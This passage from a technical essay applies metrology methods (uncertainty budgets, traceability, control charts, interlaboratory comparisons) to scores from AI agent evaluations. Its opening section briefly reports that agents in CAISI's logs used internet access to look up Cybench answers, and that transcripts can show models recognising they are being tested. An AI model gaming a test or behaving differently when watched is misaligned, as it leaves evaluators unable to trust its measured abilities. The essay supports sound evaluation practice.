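
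Somebody then has to examine the logs. According to UK AISI's *Analysis*, Inspect's tools can search transcripts for misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that a model recognised it was being tested. Transluce's *Inspect* explains that Docent, a separate analysis tool, can import the same logs. But formats still differ between tools, and shared result schemas only partly solve this problem.

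Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full before automating anything. Searches for messages such as "command not found" or "permission denied" are good at finding faults in the environment, which they advise dealing with before drawing conclusions about the agent. Word searches are less reliable for identifying the agent's behaviour. In their example, a low score on Cybench was partly due to refusals, but a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few of them because the models refused in so many ways.

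Their example also shows how easy it is to leave out a condition. Their careful table of the Cybench set-up lists the number of runs, the budget of 2.5 million tokens per trial, the tools, the operating system and what the agents knew about the test. It doesn't list internet access, which agents in CAISI's logs used to find Cybench answers. The omission is small because the table only illustrates a method, but a reader who wanted to compare its score with CAISI's would have to ask whether the agents had internet access.

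## Calculating an uncertainty budget for an agent score

Good records let an evaluator list what could have shifted a score, such as a slow provider or a loosely enforced memory limit. An uncertainty budget combines the sizes of these effects into one figure, the ± on the report. Calibration laboratories follow the method in the GUM (JCGM, *Evaluation of measurement data*, 2008). The arithmetic fits in a small spreadsheet, and most of the work is deciding which effects to include and how large each one is.

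### The GUM's method, on a gauge block

JCGM also uses a 50 mm gauge block as an example, with different numbers from EA's. The reference block is 50.000 623 mm long according to its certificate. The customer's block is 215 nm longer on average over five readings, so its length at 20 °C is 50.000 838 mm.

The staff begin with a *measurement model*, an equation containing everything that could noticeably affect the result:

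l = L + d − L (δα · θ + α · δθ)

In this equation, l is the length of the customer's block, L is the length of the reference block, and d is the measured difference between them. The terms in brackets correct for temperature. θ is how far the customer's block is from 20 °C, δθ is the difference in temperature between the two blocks, α is the reference block's expansion coefficient, and δα is the difference between the two blocks' coefficients. The best estimates of δθ and δα are both zero, so the terms in brackets don't change the calculated length. They are included because δθ and δα may not be exactly zero.

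Each input then needs a standard uncertainty. A *Type A evaluation* derives it statistically from repeated readings. If n readings have a standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty of their average is s/√n. The laboratory knows from 25 earlier readings that its comparisons have a standard deviation of 13 nm, so the average of five new readings has a standard uncertainty of 13/√5 = 5.8 nm.

A *Type B evaluation* uses any other information, such as a certificate, a handbook or an experienced person's judgement. The reference block's certificate gives ± 75 nm with a coverage factor of 3, so the standard uncertainty is 25 nm. The staff have no readings of the temperature difference between the blocks, but they are confident that it is at most 0.05 °C in either direction. JCGM treats such a case as a *rectangular distribution*, in which every value between the limits is equally likely. Its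 standard deviation is half the width of the range divided by √3, here 0.05/√3 = 0.029 °C.

JCGM says a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, especially when the Type A evaluation is based on few readings. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

The staff convert degrees into nanometres by multiplying by a *sensitivity coefficient*, the amount the result changes when one input changes by one unit. A 50 mm steel block grows by about 575 nm per degree, so 0.029 °C becomes 16.6 nm. The coefficient usually comes from the equation. When it can't, the laboratory can find it by experiment, changing one input while holding the rest constant, as Anthropic did with memory limits.

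The *law of propagation of uncertainty* combines the contributions:

u² = Σ (cᵢuᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

In this formula, u is the combined standard uncertainty, each uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of one input and cᵢ is its sensitivity coefficient. The second sum covers every pair of inputs, and rᵢⱼ is their correlation, from −1 to +1. For the gauge block, the correlations are zero and only the first sum remains:

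| Source of uncertainty | Evaluation | Contribution | Share of u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reference block | Type B | 25 nm | 62% |
| Measured difference (readings and comparator) | Types A and B | 9.7 nm | 9% |
| Difference in temperature | Type B | 16.6 nm | 28% |
| Difference in expansion coefficients | Type B | 2.9 nm | 1% |
| **Combined** | | **32 nm** | **100%** |

Because the formula adds squares, large contributions dominate the total. Better knowledge of the expansion coefficients would improve the result by less than 0.2 nm, while a better reference block would help a lot. Piano notes that one of the main benefits of a budget is that it shows where an improvement would be worth the money.

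The correlation term can matter more than any single line in the budget. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series to make 10,000 ohms. The laboratory calibrated all ten against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Without the correlation term, the formula gives the total an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. But any error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction, so the correct uncertainty is 1 ohm.

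The last step is to choose a coverage factor k and multiply the combined standard uncertainty by it. For the gauge block, JCGM uses k = 2.92 to get a 99% interval of ± 93 nm. This factor is larger than the 2.58 for a normal distribution because some of the contributions are estimated from few readings or rough judgements. For an interval of about 95%, k = 2 is often good enough.

### A budget for 89 tasks

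The following budget is illustrative. An evaluator gives an agent 89 tasks and five trials at each, 445 trials in all. The agent succeeds in 267 of them, or 60%. The results by task are:

| Successes out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 35 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 17 |

The measurement model is simple:

score = observed average + δ(resources) + δ(serving) + δ(grader)

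Each of the three corrections has a best estimate of zero, as does the temperature difference between the blocks. Every sensitivity coefficient is 1, because the evaluator estimates each effect directly in percentage points.

The uncertainty from **trial variation** comes from a Type A evaluation. For a task with a success rate p over five trials, the estimated variance between trials is p(1 − p) × 5/4. The 52 tasks that always passed or always failed contribute 0, those with one or four successes contribute 0.2, and those with two or three contribute 0.3. The average over all 89 tasks is 0.10, so the standard uncertainty of the score is √(0.10/445), or 1.50 points.

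**Resource enforcement** gets a Type B evaluation. The evaluator wants the score to hold whether a machine enforces the recommended memory strictly or allows up to three times as much, and takes a 2-point range from Anthropic's experiment. Treating that range as a rectangular distribution with a half-width of 1 point gives a standard uncertainty of 1/√3 = 0.58 points.

**Serving variation** covers changes in the provider's service, such as heavy traffic. No good measurement of this effect exists, so the evaluator again assumes a 2-point range, which gives 0.58.

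The estimate of **grader error** comes from an earlier check in which people reviewed 400 of the same grader's verdicts and found two wrong passes and two wrong failures. These cancel out, so the score needs no correction, but another 400 verdicts could easily have contained three of one and one of the other. The standard uncertainty of the net effect is √(4/400)/√400, or 0.50 points.

| Source of uncertainty | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty, these 89 tasks | Standard uncertainty, similar tasks in general |
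|---|---|---|---|
| Trial variation | Type A | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Resource enforcement | Type B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Serving variation | Type B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Grader error | Type A, earlier check | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Choice of tasks | Type A | – | 3.97 |
| **Combined** | | **1.78** | **4.35** |
| **Expanded (k = 2)** | | **3.6** | **8.7** |

If the claim concerns only these 89 tasks, the result is 60% ± 3.6 points. Running 20 trials per task would narrow the interval to ± 2.4 points, but no number of trials could get it below ± 1.9, because the other three contributions affect all the trials together.

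If the evaluator spread the five trials over a week, changes in the service would already have increased the differences between trials. A separate serving line in the budget would then count part of the effect twice, which JCGM warns against. If all the trials ran in one afternoon, they shared the same traffic, so the separate line is necessary.

### These tasks or similar tasks

The last column of the table is for an evaluator who wants to say how well the agent does at tasks of this kind. The 89 tasks are then a sample, and a different sample would have given a different score. To estimate this effect, the evaluator takes the variance of the 89 success rates, 0.16, and subtracts the 0.02 that comes from having only five trials per task. The remaining 0.14 is the variance between tasks, which gives a standard uncertainty of √(0.14/89), or 3.97 points. This component accounts for 83% of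 the combined variance and widens the interval to ± 8.7 points.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws a central distinction between *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in that set. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean.

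The textbook formula for a proportion, applied to all 445 trials, gives a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points. That is too high for the chance variation on these tasks (1.5 points) and far too low for similar tasks in general (about 4.2 points from trials and tasks together). The formula treats the trials as unrelated, although each task supplied five of them.

The two claims also call for different test plans. Running five trials on each of 89 tasks costs about as much as running one trial on each of 445 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the second plan is much better because it would reduce the interval from ± 8.7 to about ± 5.0. However, with one trial per task, the evaluator can't tell an inconsistent agent from one that always passes some tasks and always fails others. Running two or three trials on at least some of the tasks would make it possible to tell them apart.

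Keller and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, the *generalised linear mixed model*. A simple version for pass-or-fail questions looks like this:

log [p / (1 − p)] = a + b

Here p is the probability that an AI model answers a question correctly, a is the model's ability and b is how easy the question is. The logarithm keeps p between 0 and 1. A model with a = 1 has a 73% chance on an average question (b = 0) and a 27% chance on a hard one (b = −2). The method is called "mixed" because it treats some effects as fixed and others, here question difficulty, as random draws from a wider population.

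The study ran 22 language models on three question benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, the mixed model gave about the same generalised accuracy as simpler methods but had narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so evidence that one model is better on a test can fall short of showing that it is better at that kind of question.

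A mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to check. They were more consistent across attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the arguments, but their success varied more from question to question. The estimates of question difficulty can reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

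The narrower intervals require more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. For agent evaluations, the hardest assumption to defend is that the tasks are a random sample from some larger set, and the simpler calculation of 3.97 points also depends on it. Benchmark builders usually pick tasks that are interesting, gradable and not too easy. Several tasks may come from the same software project, in which case 89 tasks contain less information than 89 unrelated ones. So ± 8.7 is best read as the uncertainty for more tasks that the same people might have chosen in the same way, and it gives little information about how the agent would perform on a company's own work.

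### Graders that favour particular models

The grader line in the budget is based on the assumption that grading mistakes affect all models equally. But a model used as a grader might score Model N 2 points too high because its explanations are tidy, while scoring Model M without bias. Increasing the number of tasks from 89 to 8,900 would make the average more precise but would not remove the 2-point error.

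This effect turned out to be large in some of the tests by Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, which analysed 350,000 verdicts by AI graders. The main experiments combined up to 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and nine graders scored the responses from 0 to 5, three times over. The responses answered prompts from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three benchmarks for chat models, and from a fourth set that Anand selected for its power to tell systems apart. These are not agent evaluations, but the same algebra applies wherever a model grades an agent's work:

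error variance = V(system × task)/T + V(system × grader)/G + V(system × task × grader)/(T G) + V(repeat)/(T G R)

T is the number of tasks, G is the number of graders, and R is the number of times each grader repeats a verdict. V(system × grader) is the variance from graders disagreeing about which systems are better. This term is divided only by G, so adding tasks doesn't reduce it.

Anand expresses the consequence as a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. By convention, 0.8 is acceptable. With one grader, there is a ceiling that no number of tasks can raise:

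| Prompts from | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, all nine graders | Graders needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The grader counts assume 30 prompts. Anand treats the results for the six current graders as the main result, which is the fairer test because the full panel also includes a deliberately weak grader and an outdated one. With only the six current graders, one good grader is enough for half of the prompt sets.

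Better instructions can help as much as extra graders. When graders used MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched material. In a smaller experiment, asking graders which of two responses was better almost removed the problem, with a ceiling of 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. This is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this type, so evaluators using this method need to run every comparison in both orders.

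Anand also found a fault that could spoil any estimate of grader variation. The service that relayed requests to the graders was returning stored replies, so at first 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were exact copies of earlier ones and the graders appeared perfectly consistent. Response identifiers in the logs showed which verdicts were copies.

A test script can also favour particular models, for instance by checking for an error message in the wording that one model tends to use. Rerunning the script won't reveal this, because the same error occurs every time. The evaluator has to check the script's verdicts separately for each model, and the 400 verdicts in the example would ideally have included a good number from every model in the comparison.

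If a grader gives its verdicts as probabilities, the evaluator can carry them into the score with the scheme of Bilson and colleagues, which uses the probability of each category as an input to the next calculation. Suppose the grader is 95% sure of each of its 445 verdicts. The expected score is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%, and the verdicts add a standard uncertainty of about 1.0 point. This works only if the grader is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated. A faulty test that affects all five trials of a task violates the second condition.

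### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose Model N scores 66% on the same 89 tasks, and the agent with 60% is running Model M. Each score has an uncertainty of ± 8.7 points for similar tasks in general, so the intervals overlap heavily. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the models can't be told apart. Both scores depend on the same tasks, and if the tasks happen to be hard, both scores are low. For the difference between two scores, the propagation formula becomes:

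u²(N − M) = u²(N) + u²(M) − 2 r u(N) u(M)

The correlation term is now negative because one score is subtracted from the other. Running both models on the same tasks therefore reduces the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, whereas the shared standard increased the uncertainty of the total resistance of the ten resistors in series.

The evaluator can avoid estimating r by making a *paired comparison*. They subtract Model M's success rate from Model N's on each task, then divide the standard deviation of the 89 differences by √89. If the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, the result is a standard uncertainty of about 3.3 points, which covers both the choice of tasks and the variation between trials.

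The effects of memory, serving and grading also cancel if they change both scores by the same amount. The evidence from harnesses and memory limits suggests that they often don't, so it is safer to keep them in the budget for both models:

| Claim | Calculation | Expanded uncertainty of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model N is better at similar tasks | Scores treated as unrelated | ± 12.3 points |
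| Model N is better at similar tasks | Paired, other effects kept | ± 7.1 points |
| Model N is better at these 89 tasks | Trial variation and other effects | ± 5.0 points |

A 6-point lead lets the evaluator say that Model N is better on this benchmark, but a claim about similar tasks would need more evidence. Pairing takes no extra work if both models attempt the same tasks and the evaluator publishes results for each task. Someone who has only the two totals has to use the ± 12.3.

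Few published comparisons seem to include this calculation. Anand computes the smallest difference between two systems that a test can reliably detect when both do the same tasks, as 1.96 × √(2 × error variance). For MT-Bench, with one grader and 30 prompts, this was 0.63 points on a 0–5 scale. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered from published papers were smaller than this, and would still have been too small to detect reliably with the benchmark's full 80 prompts. These results use Anand's own scoring rules, which separate systems less well than MT-Bench's do, so some of the 17 improvements may be real.

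### What to leave out of the budget

The evaluator should correct any known error. If one task's hidden tests reject valid repairs, the evaluator should fix the tests and regrade the five trials. Widening the interval by a point instead, to be safe, would leave the score too low and hide the reason. JCGM accepts that approach only in very special circumstances. Any doubt about the correction belongs in the budget, for example if reviewers can't agree whether two of the repairs are valid.

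Blunders don't belong in an uncertainty budget. If somebody tested the wrong version of the model, no reasonable interval covers the mistake, and the evaluator has to repeat the run.

The budget also excludes settings that change the measurand. It includes only variation within a range that the definition allows, like the memory range in the example. The evaluator who reported 60% under limited memory shouldn't widen the interval in case a reader has a machine with no memory limit. An interval covering every possible memory limit, harness and token budget would probably run from 20% to 90%, which is too wide to be useful.

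### False precision

Some evaluators will object that such a budget looks more scientific than it is. Its result is given to a decimal place, although one of its four lines is a guess and another comes from a different experiment.

Changing the guess shows how much it affects the interval. If the range for serving variation were 4 points instead of 2, the interval would grow from ± 3.6 to ± 4.1, which would rarely affect a decision. If the range were 10 points, the interval would be ± 6.7, and the guess would be the largest contributor to it. In that case the objection is right, and the evaluator should measure the effect before publishing. JCGM gives similar advice about any rectangular distribution that contributes significantly.

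Leaving the line out treats the effect as exactly zero. That is also a guess, and it is more precise than a 2-point range and much harder to defend. The objection to the decimal place is fair, though. Supplement 1 to the GUM says that one or perhaps two significant digits are usually sufficient, so the report could give the score as "60% ± 4 points". The budget should appear next to it, with the guesses labelled.

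### Interactions and lopsided distributions

The propagation formula works best when effects add up, but some effects interact. For instance, a slow provider and a short time limit might each lower the score by 1 point alone but by 6 points together.

Gauge blocks have interactions too. In the measurement model, the difference between the expansion coefficients is multiplied by the deviation from 20 °C, and both are uncertain. The basic formula leaves out part of this effect, and when JCGM adds the missing terms, the combined uncertainty rises from 32 to 34 nm. Metrologists can calculate such terms because they know the equation. Agent evaluators have no such equation, so they need to vary several conditions at once, for example by giving each trial a random combination of memory limit and time of day. The differences between trials then include the interactions, but this method requires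 more trials. Interactions are probably the most serious objection here to the arithmetic itself, because the harness and model effects described earlier clearly aren't additive.

The uncertainty in an agent's score can be lopsided. An interval of 98% ± 4 points would extend to an impossible 102%, and some faults can only lower a score. The GUM's supplement offers a *Monte Carlo method* for lopsided distributions. The evaluator chooses a distribution for each input, and a computer draws one value from each, calculates the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

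Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unnoticed server fault lowered the score by 10 points, to 60%. The other uncertainties are unchanged, with a combined value of 1.78. The propagation formula puts the corrected score at 61% ± 7.0, or 54% to 68%. A Monte Carlo calculation gives about 57% to 71%. The formula's interval includes very unlikely low scores and leaves out most of the cases in which the fault occurred.

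For a simple sum or difference, a Monte Carlo simulation gives the same uncertainty as the propagation formula. Piano calculates the uncertainty of a calliper measurement with the formula, a spreadsheet and a simulation, and gets 0.28 mm each time. But *Uncertainty of the variation in length of gauge blocks by mechanical comparison* (2012) finds that one routine check needs the simulation because the formula can't be used at all. The check measures a gauge block at five points to see how much its length varies. This variation is the largest length minus the smallest, so it can never be negative, and random errors tend to increase it. Random variation similarly inflates an agent's best score across several harnesses.

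The supplement's method still depends on the chosen measurement model and distributions. Simulating a million draws doesn't improve a guess about the server fault, and the smooth histogram may make the guess look better than it is.

### Sources that nobody thought of

A budget can't include an effect that nobody has recognised, as JCGM acknowledges, and missing one can make the stated uncertainty much too small. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. The modern value is 299,792 km/s, so the error was four times the stated uncertainty. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past values of several physical constants with later, better ones and found that physicists had consistently understated their uncertainties.

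This is strong evidence against taking an interval at face value. If experts on much simpler quantities were overconfident, agent evaluators probably are too, so ± 4 points is better treated as a minimum uncertainty. But the same history also supports stating uncertainties. Because Birge had written "± 4", later physicists could see that a result 16 km/s higher was a real conflict and that somebody had missed something. Without a stated uncertainty, they might have attributed the gap to ordinary scatter.

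An evaluator can make a similar check without waiting decades. In the example, trial and serving variation together should produce a standard deviation of about 1.6 points when the whole evaluation is repeated on different days with the same tasks, machines and grader. If the measured standard deviation is 3 points, the budget is missing something that changes from day to day. The check can't detect effects that are the same every time, such as a flaw in the evaluator's own copy of the environment. To find those, JCGM recommends measuring the same thing by another method or in another laboratory.

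## Tracing scores to shared references and comparing evaluators

A second laboratory can expose an error that the first makes every time, provided both know what their results refer to. Two machine shops in different countries can compare shaft thicknesses because both measure in metres. Two evaluators who report success rates have no such shared unit, and it isn't obvious what they could use instead.

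### From a micrometer to the metre

A machinist who measures a 50 mm shaft with a micrometer trusts the instrument because it gave the right reading on a gauge block. An accredited laboratory measured that block against its own reference block, and a national institute measured the reference block with laser light of a known wavelength. The metre is defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second. A result has *metrological traceability* when an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations like this one, each with a stated uncertainty, links it to a reference.

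The table uses EA's figures for the two blocks and a typical figure for a workshop micrometer:

| Link | Comparison | Expanded uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the metre | – | None |
| National institute | Reference block with laser light | ± 30 nm |
| Accredited laboratory | Customer's block with reference block | ± 69 nm |
| Workshop | Micrometer with customer's block | ± 2,000 nm |

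The uncertainty grows at each link because every laboratory inherits the uncertainty of the one above and adds its own. The accredited laboratory adds about ± 62 nm, which combines with the inherited ± 30 nm to make ± 69 nm. Careful work can keep the added uncertainty small but can't remove the inherited part. This matters little to the machinist, since a perfect gauge block would reduce the micrometer's uncertainty of ± 2,000 nm by only about 1 nm.

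Coding ability has no unit like the metre. Neither does Rockwell hardness, so metrologists agreed on a procedure for measuring it. National institutes keep standard hardness machines that follow this procedure and use them to assign values to steel test blocks. Other laboratories check their own machines against those blocks. JCGM's definition of traceability allows this because the reference can be a measurement procedure or a physical standard as well as a unit.

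The agent equivalent would be a frozen package of tasks, environment, harness, budget and grader, plus a reference agent's score on it. Evaluators who could reproduce that score would have good grounds for comparing their other results. They would still not know how those results related to coding ability in general. Some organisation would also have to maintain the package.

### What a provenance record can prove

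Evaluators sometimes call a result traceable when they mean that it has a *provenance record*, a documented trail of the versions and inputs used to produce it. Such a record is valuable, but it includes no comparison with a reference.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | Which release somebody reports using | Whether anybody edited it afterwards |
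| Hash (a fingerprint of a file) | That two files are identical | Whether either is correct |
| Digital signature | That the holder of a key approved the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the signer made a mistake |
| Calibration | How far a result lies from a reference value, within a stated uncertainty | Whether the reference is right |

Suppose the evaluator of Model M signs the complete log of the 200 repair tasks, and five of the hidden test scripts reject correct repairs. The signature is valid and every hash matches, but the score is still wrong. A gauge block's serial number has the same limitation. It identifies the block that the laboratory calibrated but doesn't give the block's length.

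Traceability also requires provenance records, because a calibration certificate is worthless if nobody knows which block it belongs to. These records are fairly easy to produce for agents, but references are scarce, so most of what follows is about references.

### Known solutions and idle agents

An evaluator can start with two checks whose correct results are known in advance. One is to run a known solution through the same environment and grader as the agent's work. For the calendar repair, the evaluator would apply the developers' own fix and run the twelve hidden tests. If the fix fails, the environment or the grader is broken. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend such an automatic solver in their checklist for benchmark developers. This check takes little compute because no AI model has to run.

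The other check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should fail every task. On the airline part of τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses succeeded on 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on 35%. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent is supposed to recognise this and decline, but the grader did not distinguish declining from doing nothing.

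These checks resemble the freezing and boiling points of water, which instrument makers used to mark thermometers. A thermometer can be right at both points and wrong at 50 °C. Likewise, a grader can accept the official repair, reject an untouched program and still accept a half-finished repair. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that incorrect patches could pass the tests for 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator could also test the grader on plausible but wrong repairs, though this takes more effort because a programmer has to write them.

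### NIST's sequestered tests

A common set of tasks could serve as a reference, but developers may train on public tasks, deliberately or by accident. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its data secret (NIST, 2026). Dataset owners submit unpublished data with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs and scores the models. It plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

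The programme is still very small. It began with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases. NIST's *FAQs* say the first tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. According to NIST's announcement, all three involve image analysis by models that take in pictures and text, so none is an agent evaluation.

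AITE works like a central laboratory to which everyone sends their thermometers. Models tested there get comparable scores because they face the same data, metrics and scoring. But NIST doesn't release the tasks, so another evaluator can't use them to check its own harness or grader. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Zhu and colleagues could try an idle agent on τ-bench because the benchmark is public, but outsiders will have to rely on NIST to run such checks on AITE. NIST could publish the results without revealing any tasks.

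Even a flawless secret test would have a limited scope. NIST warns against expecting performance on AITE's tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, but says that some generalisation might become possible once the programme has many more tasks.

### Control charts for reference runs

The laboratory uses a check standard in the thermometer bath to find out whether its own set-up has changed. For an agent evaluation, the closest equivalent is a fixed open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. The evaluator stores a copy, runs it on their own hardware and gives it the same tasks every week. The model can't change, so a lasting shift in its score has to come from the harness, the environment, the grader or the machines. A model that completes about half of the tasks is a good choice, because the score of one that fails nearly everything can't fall much further.

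A *control chart* plots such results over time, with limits calculated from a period when everything was working. Suppose the reference model attempts 89 tasks five times each, and its baseline runs average 48% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The usual limits are three standard deviations from the average, here 43.5% and 52.5%. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a result falls outside them by chance about once in 370 runs. The evaluator also charts the hosted Model M, which averages 60% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so its limits are 55.2% and 64.8%.

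| Week | Reference model, own hardware | Model M, online service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% | 60.9% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| 3 | 47.9% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 49.2% | 54.8% (below limit) |
| 5 | 48.1% | 55.5% |
| 6 | 47.4% | 60.2% |
| 7 | 42.9% (below limit) | 54.6% (below limit) |
| 8 | 43.4% (below limit) | 55.1% (below limit) |

In these invented results, Model M drops below its limit in week 4 while the reference model stays steady, which suggests that the online service caused the drop. In week 7 both scores fall, so the evaluator should look for a cause the two models share, such as a new version of the harness. Without the reference model, weeks 4 and 7 would look the same.

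Small changes are much harder to spot. A fault that lowers the reference model's score by 3 points would push it past the limit in only about one run in six. Laboratories therefore use additional rules, such as treating eight results in a row on the same side of the average as a warning. If nothing has changed, the chance of seeing that pattern in any given eight runs is less than 1%, whereas a 3-point drop would usually produce it within eight weeks. Using only 30 of the 89 tasks would save money, but it would raise the standard deviation to about 2.6 points and make the chart even less sensitive.

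A reference model can also fail to reveal faults that affect only newer models. If an updated harness no longer passes on the reasoning-effort setting, a reference model without that setting will score the same as before. Evaluators would have to replace the reference model every year or two anyway as the tasks get harder, and run the old and new models side by side for a while so that they can compare new results on the chart with earlier ones.

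### Faults in a hosted model and its harness

Hosted models can change without notice. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three faults in the company's servers lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how requests were spread across servers on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

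Two other faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other was a compiler bug that could make the model drop the most probable next word. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on.

The name "Claude Sonnet 4" stayed the same throughout, so an evaluator who tested it in July and again at the end of August could have recorded a decline in the model when only the servers had changed. Two evaluators testing in the same week on different platforms could also have had quite different conditions, because misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

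Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The control chart above would probably have missed it too. Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, later messages tended to go there as well, so misrouting 16% of requests would affect roughly 16% of trials. If those trials succeeded 40% of the time instead of 60%, Model M's score would fall by 3.2 points, which the chart would flag about one time in six. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, the score would fall by less than 0.2 points.

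Checks for particular faults can be more sensitive than a success rate. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones. It also said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that customers use. An outside evaluator could track the share of malformed tool calls or empty replies, which may change before the success rate does.

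Between March and April 2026, the fault was in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. People who used the models directly through its API were unaffected. One change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another added a single instruction to keep messages short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

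The remaining change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Weekly reference runs would almost certainly have missed this, because an automated trial rarely sits idle for an hour. Some Anthropic staff were also using a different build from the public one, and the company has promised that more of them will use the public version. An evaluator who tracks a product's scores over time needs to run the version its customers run, and ideally use it in a similar way.

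### Comparing results from two laboratories

A control chart can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. To find such faults, laboratories measure the same item and compare results. ILAC (2024), the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories, defines an *interlaboratory comparison* as two or more laboratories measuring or testing the same or similar items under conditions set in advance. In *proficiency testing*, the organiser also judges each participant against criteria set beforehand. Typically, the laboratories pass a gauge block from one to the next, and each learns the reference value only after submitting its own result.

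ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to take part in proficiency testing or other comparisons where these are available and appropriate. The other comparisons can be informal, and Eurachem's *Interlaboratory comparisons other than proficiency testing* (2024) notes that the standard gives no guidance on what they might be. ILAC wants laboratories to decide how often to take part based on factors such as the stability and complexity of their methods, staff turnover and the source of their traceability. By those criteria, agent evaluators should compare results very often.

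A common way to judge agreement between two results is:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, usually with a coverage factor of 2. If E lies between −1 and 1, the results count as agreeing.

Suppose one evaluator reports 65.0% ± 3.6 points for an agent on the 89 tasks and another reports 60.0% ± 3.6. The difference is 5.0 and the square root is √(3.6² + 3.6²) = 5.09, so E is 0.98 and the scores barely agree. If both uncertainties are right and the evaluators are measuring the same thing, a gap this large occurs only about once in 20 comparisons, so conscientious evaluators would probably still look for a cause.

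The verdict depends heavily on the stated uncertainties. If both evaluators included only trial variation in their uncertainty budgets, they would each state ± 3.0 and get an E of 1.18, which counts as disagreement. An evaluator can also pass by overstating its uncertainty. If one of them claimed ± 10 points, E would drop to 0.47, so the organiser of a scheme should check that the stated uncertainties are reasonable.

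The formula also assumes that the two results have unrelated errors. The ± 8.7 points from the earlier budget includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which doesn't contribute to this difference because both evaluators ran the same 89 tasks. Using ± 8.7 here would give an E of 0.41 and could hide a real fault.

### The international network's joint tests

Government institutes have run several joint tests that resemble interlaboratory comparisons. In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the model Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of questions. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives separate results for each institute on two of them. (The network has since taken the longer name used earlier.) On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores initially differed by more than 5 points:

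| Institute | First score | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | – | 94.8% ± 0.6 |
| United States | – | 96.4% ± 0.5 |

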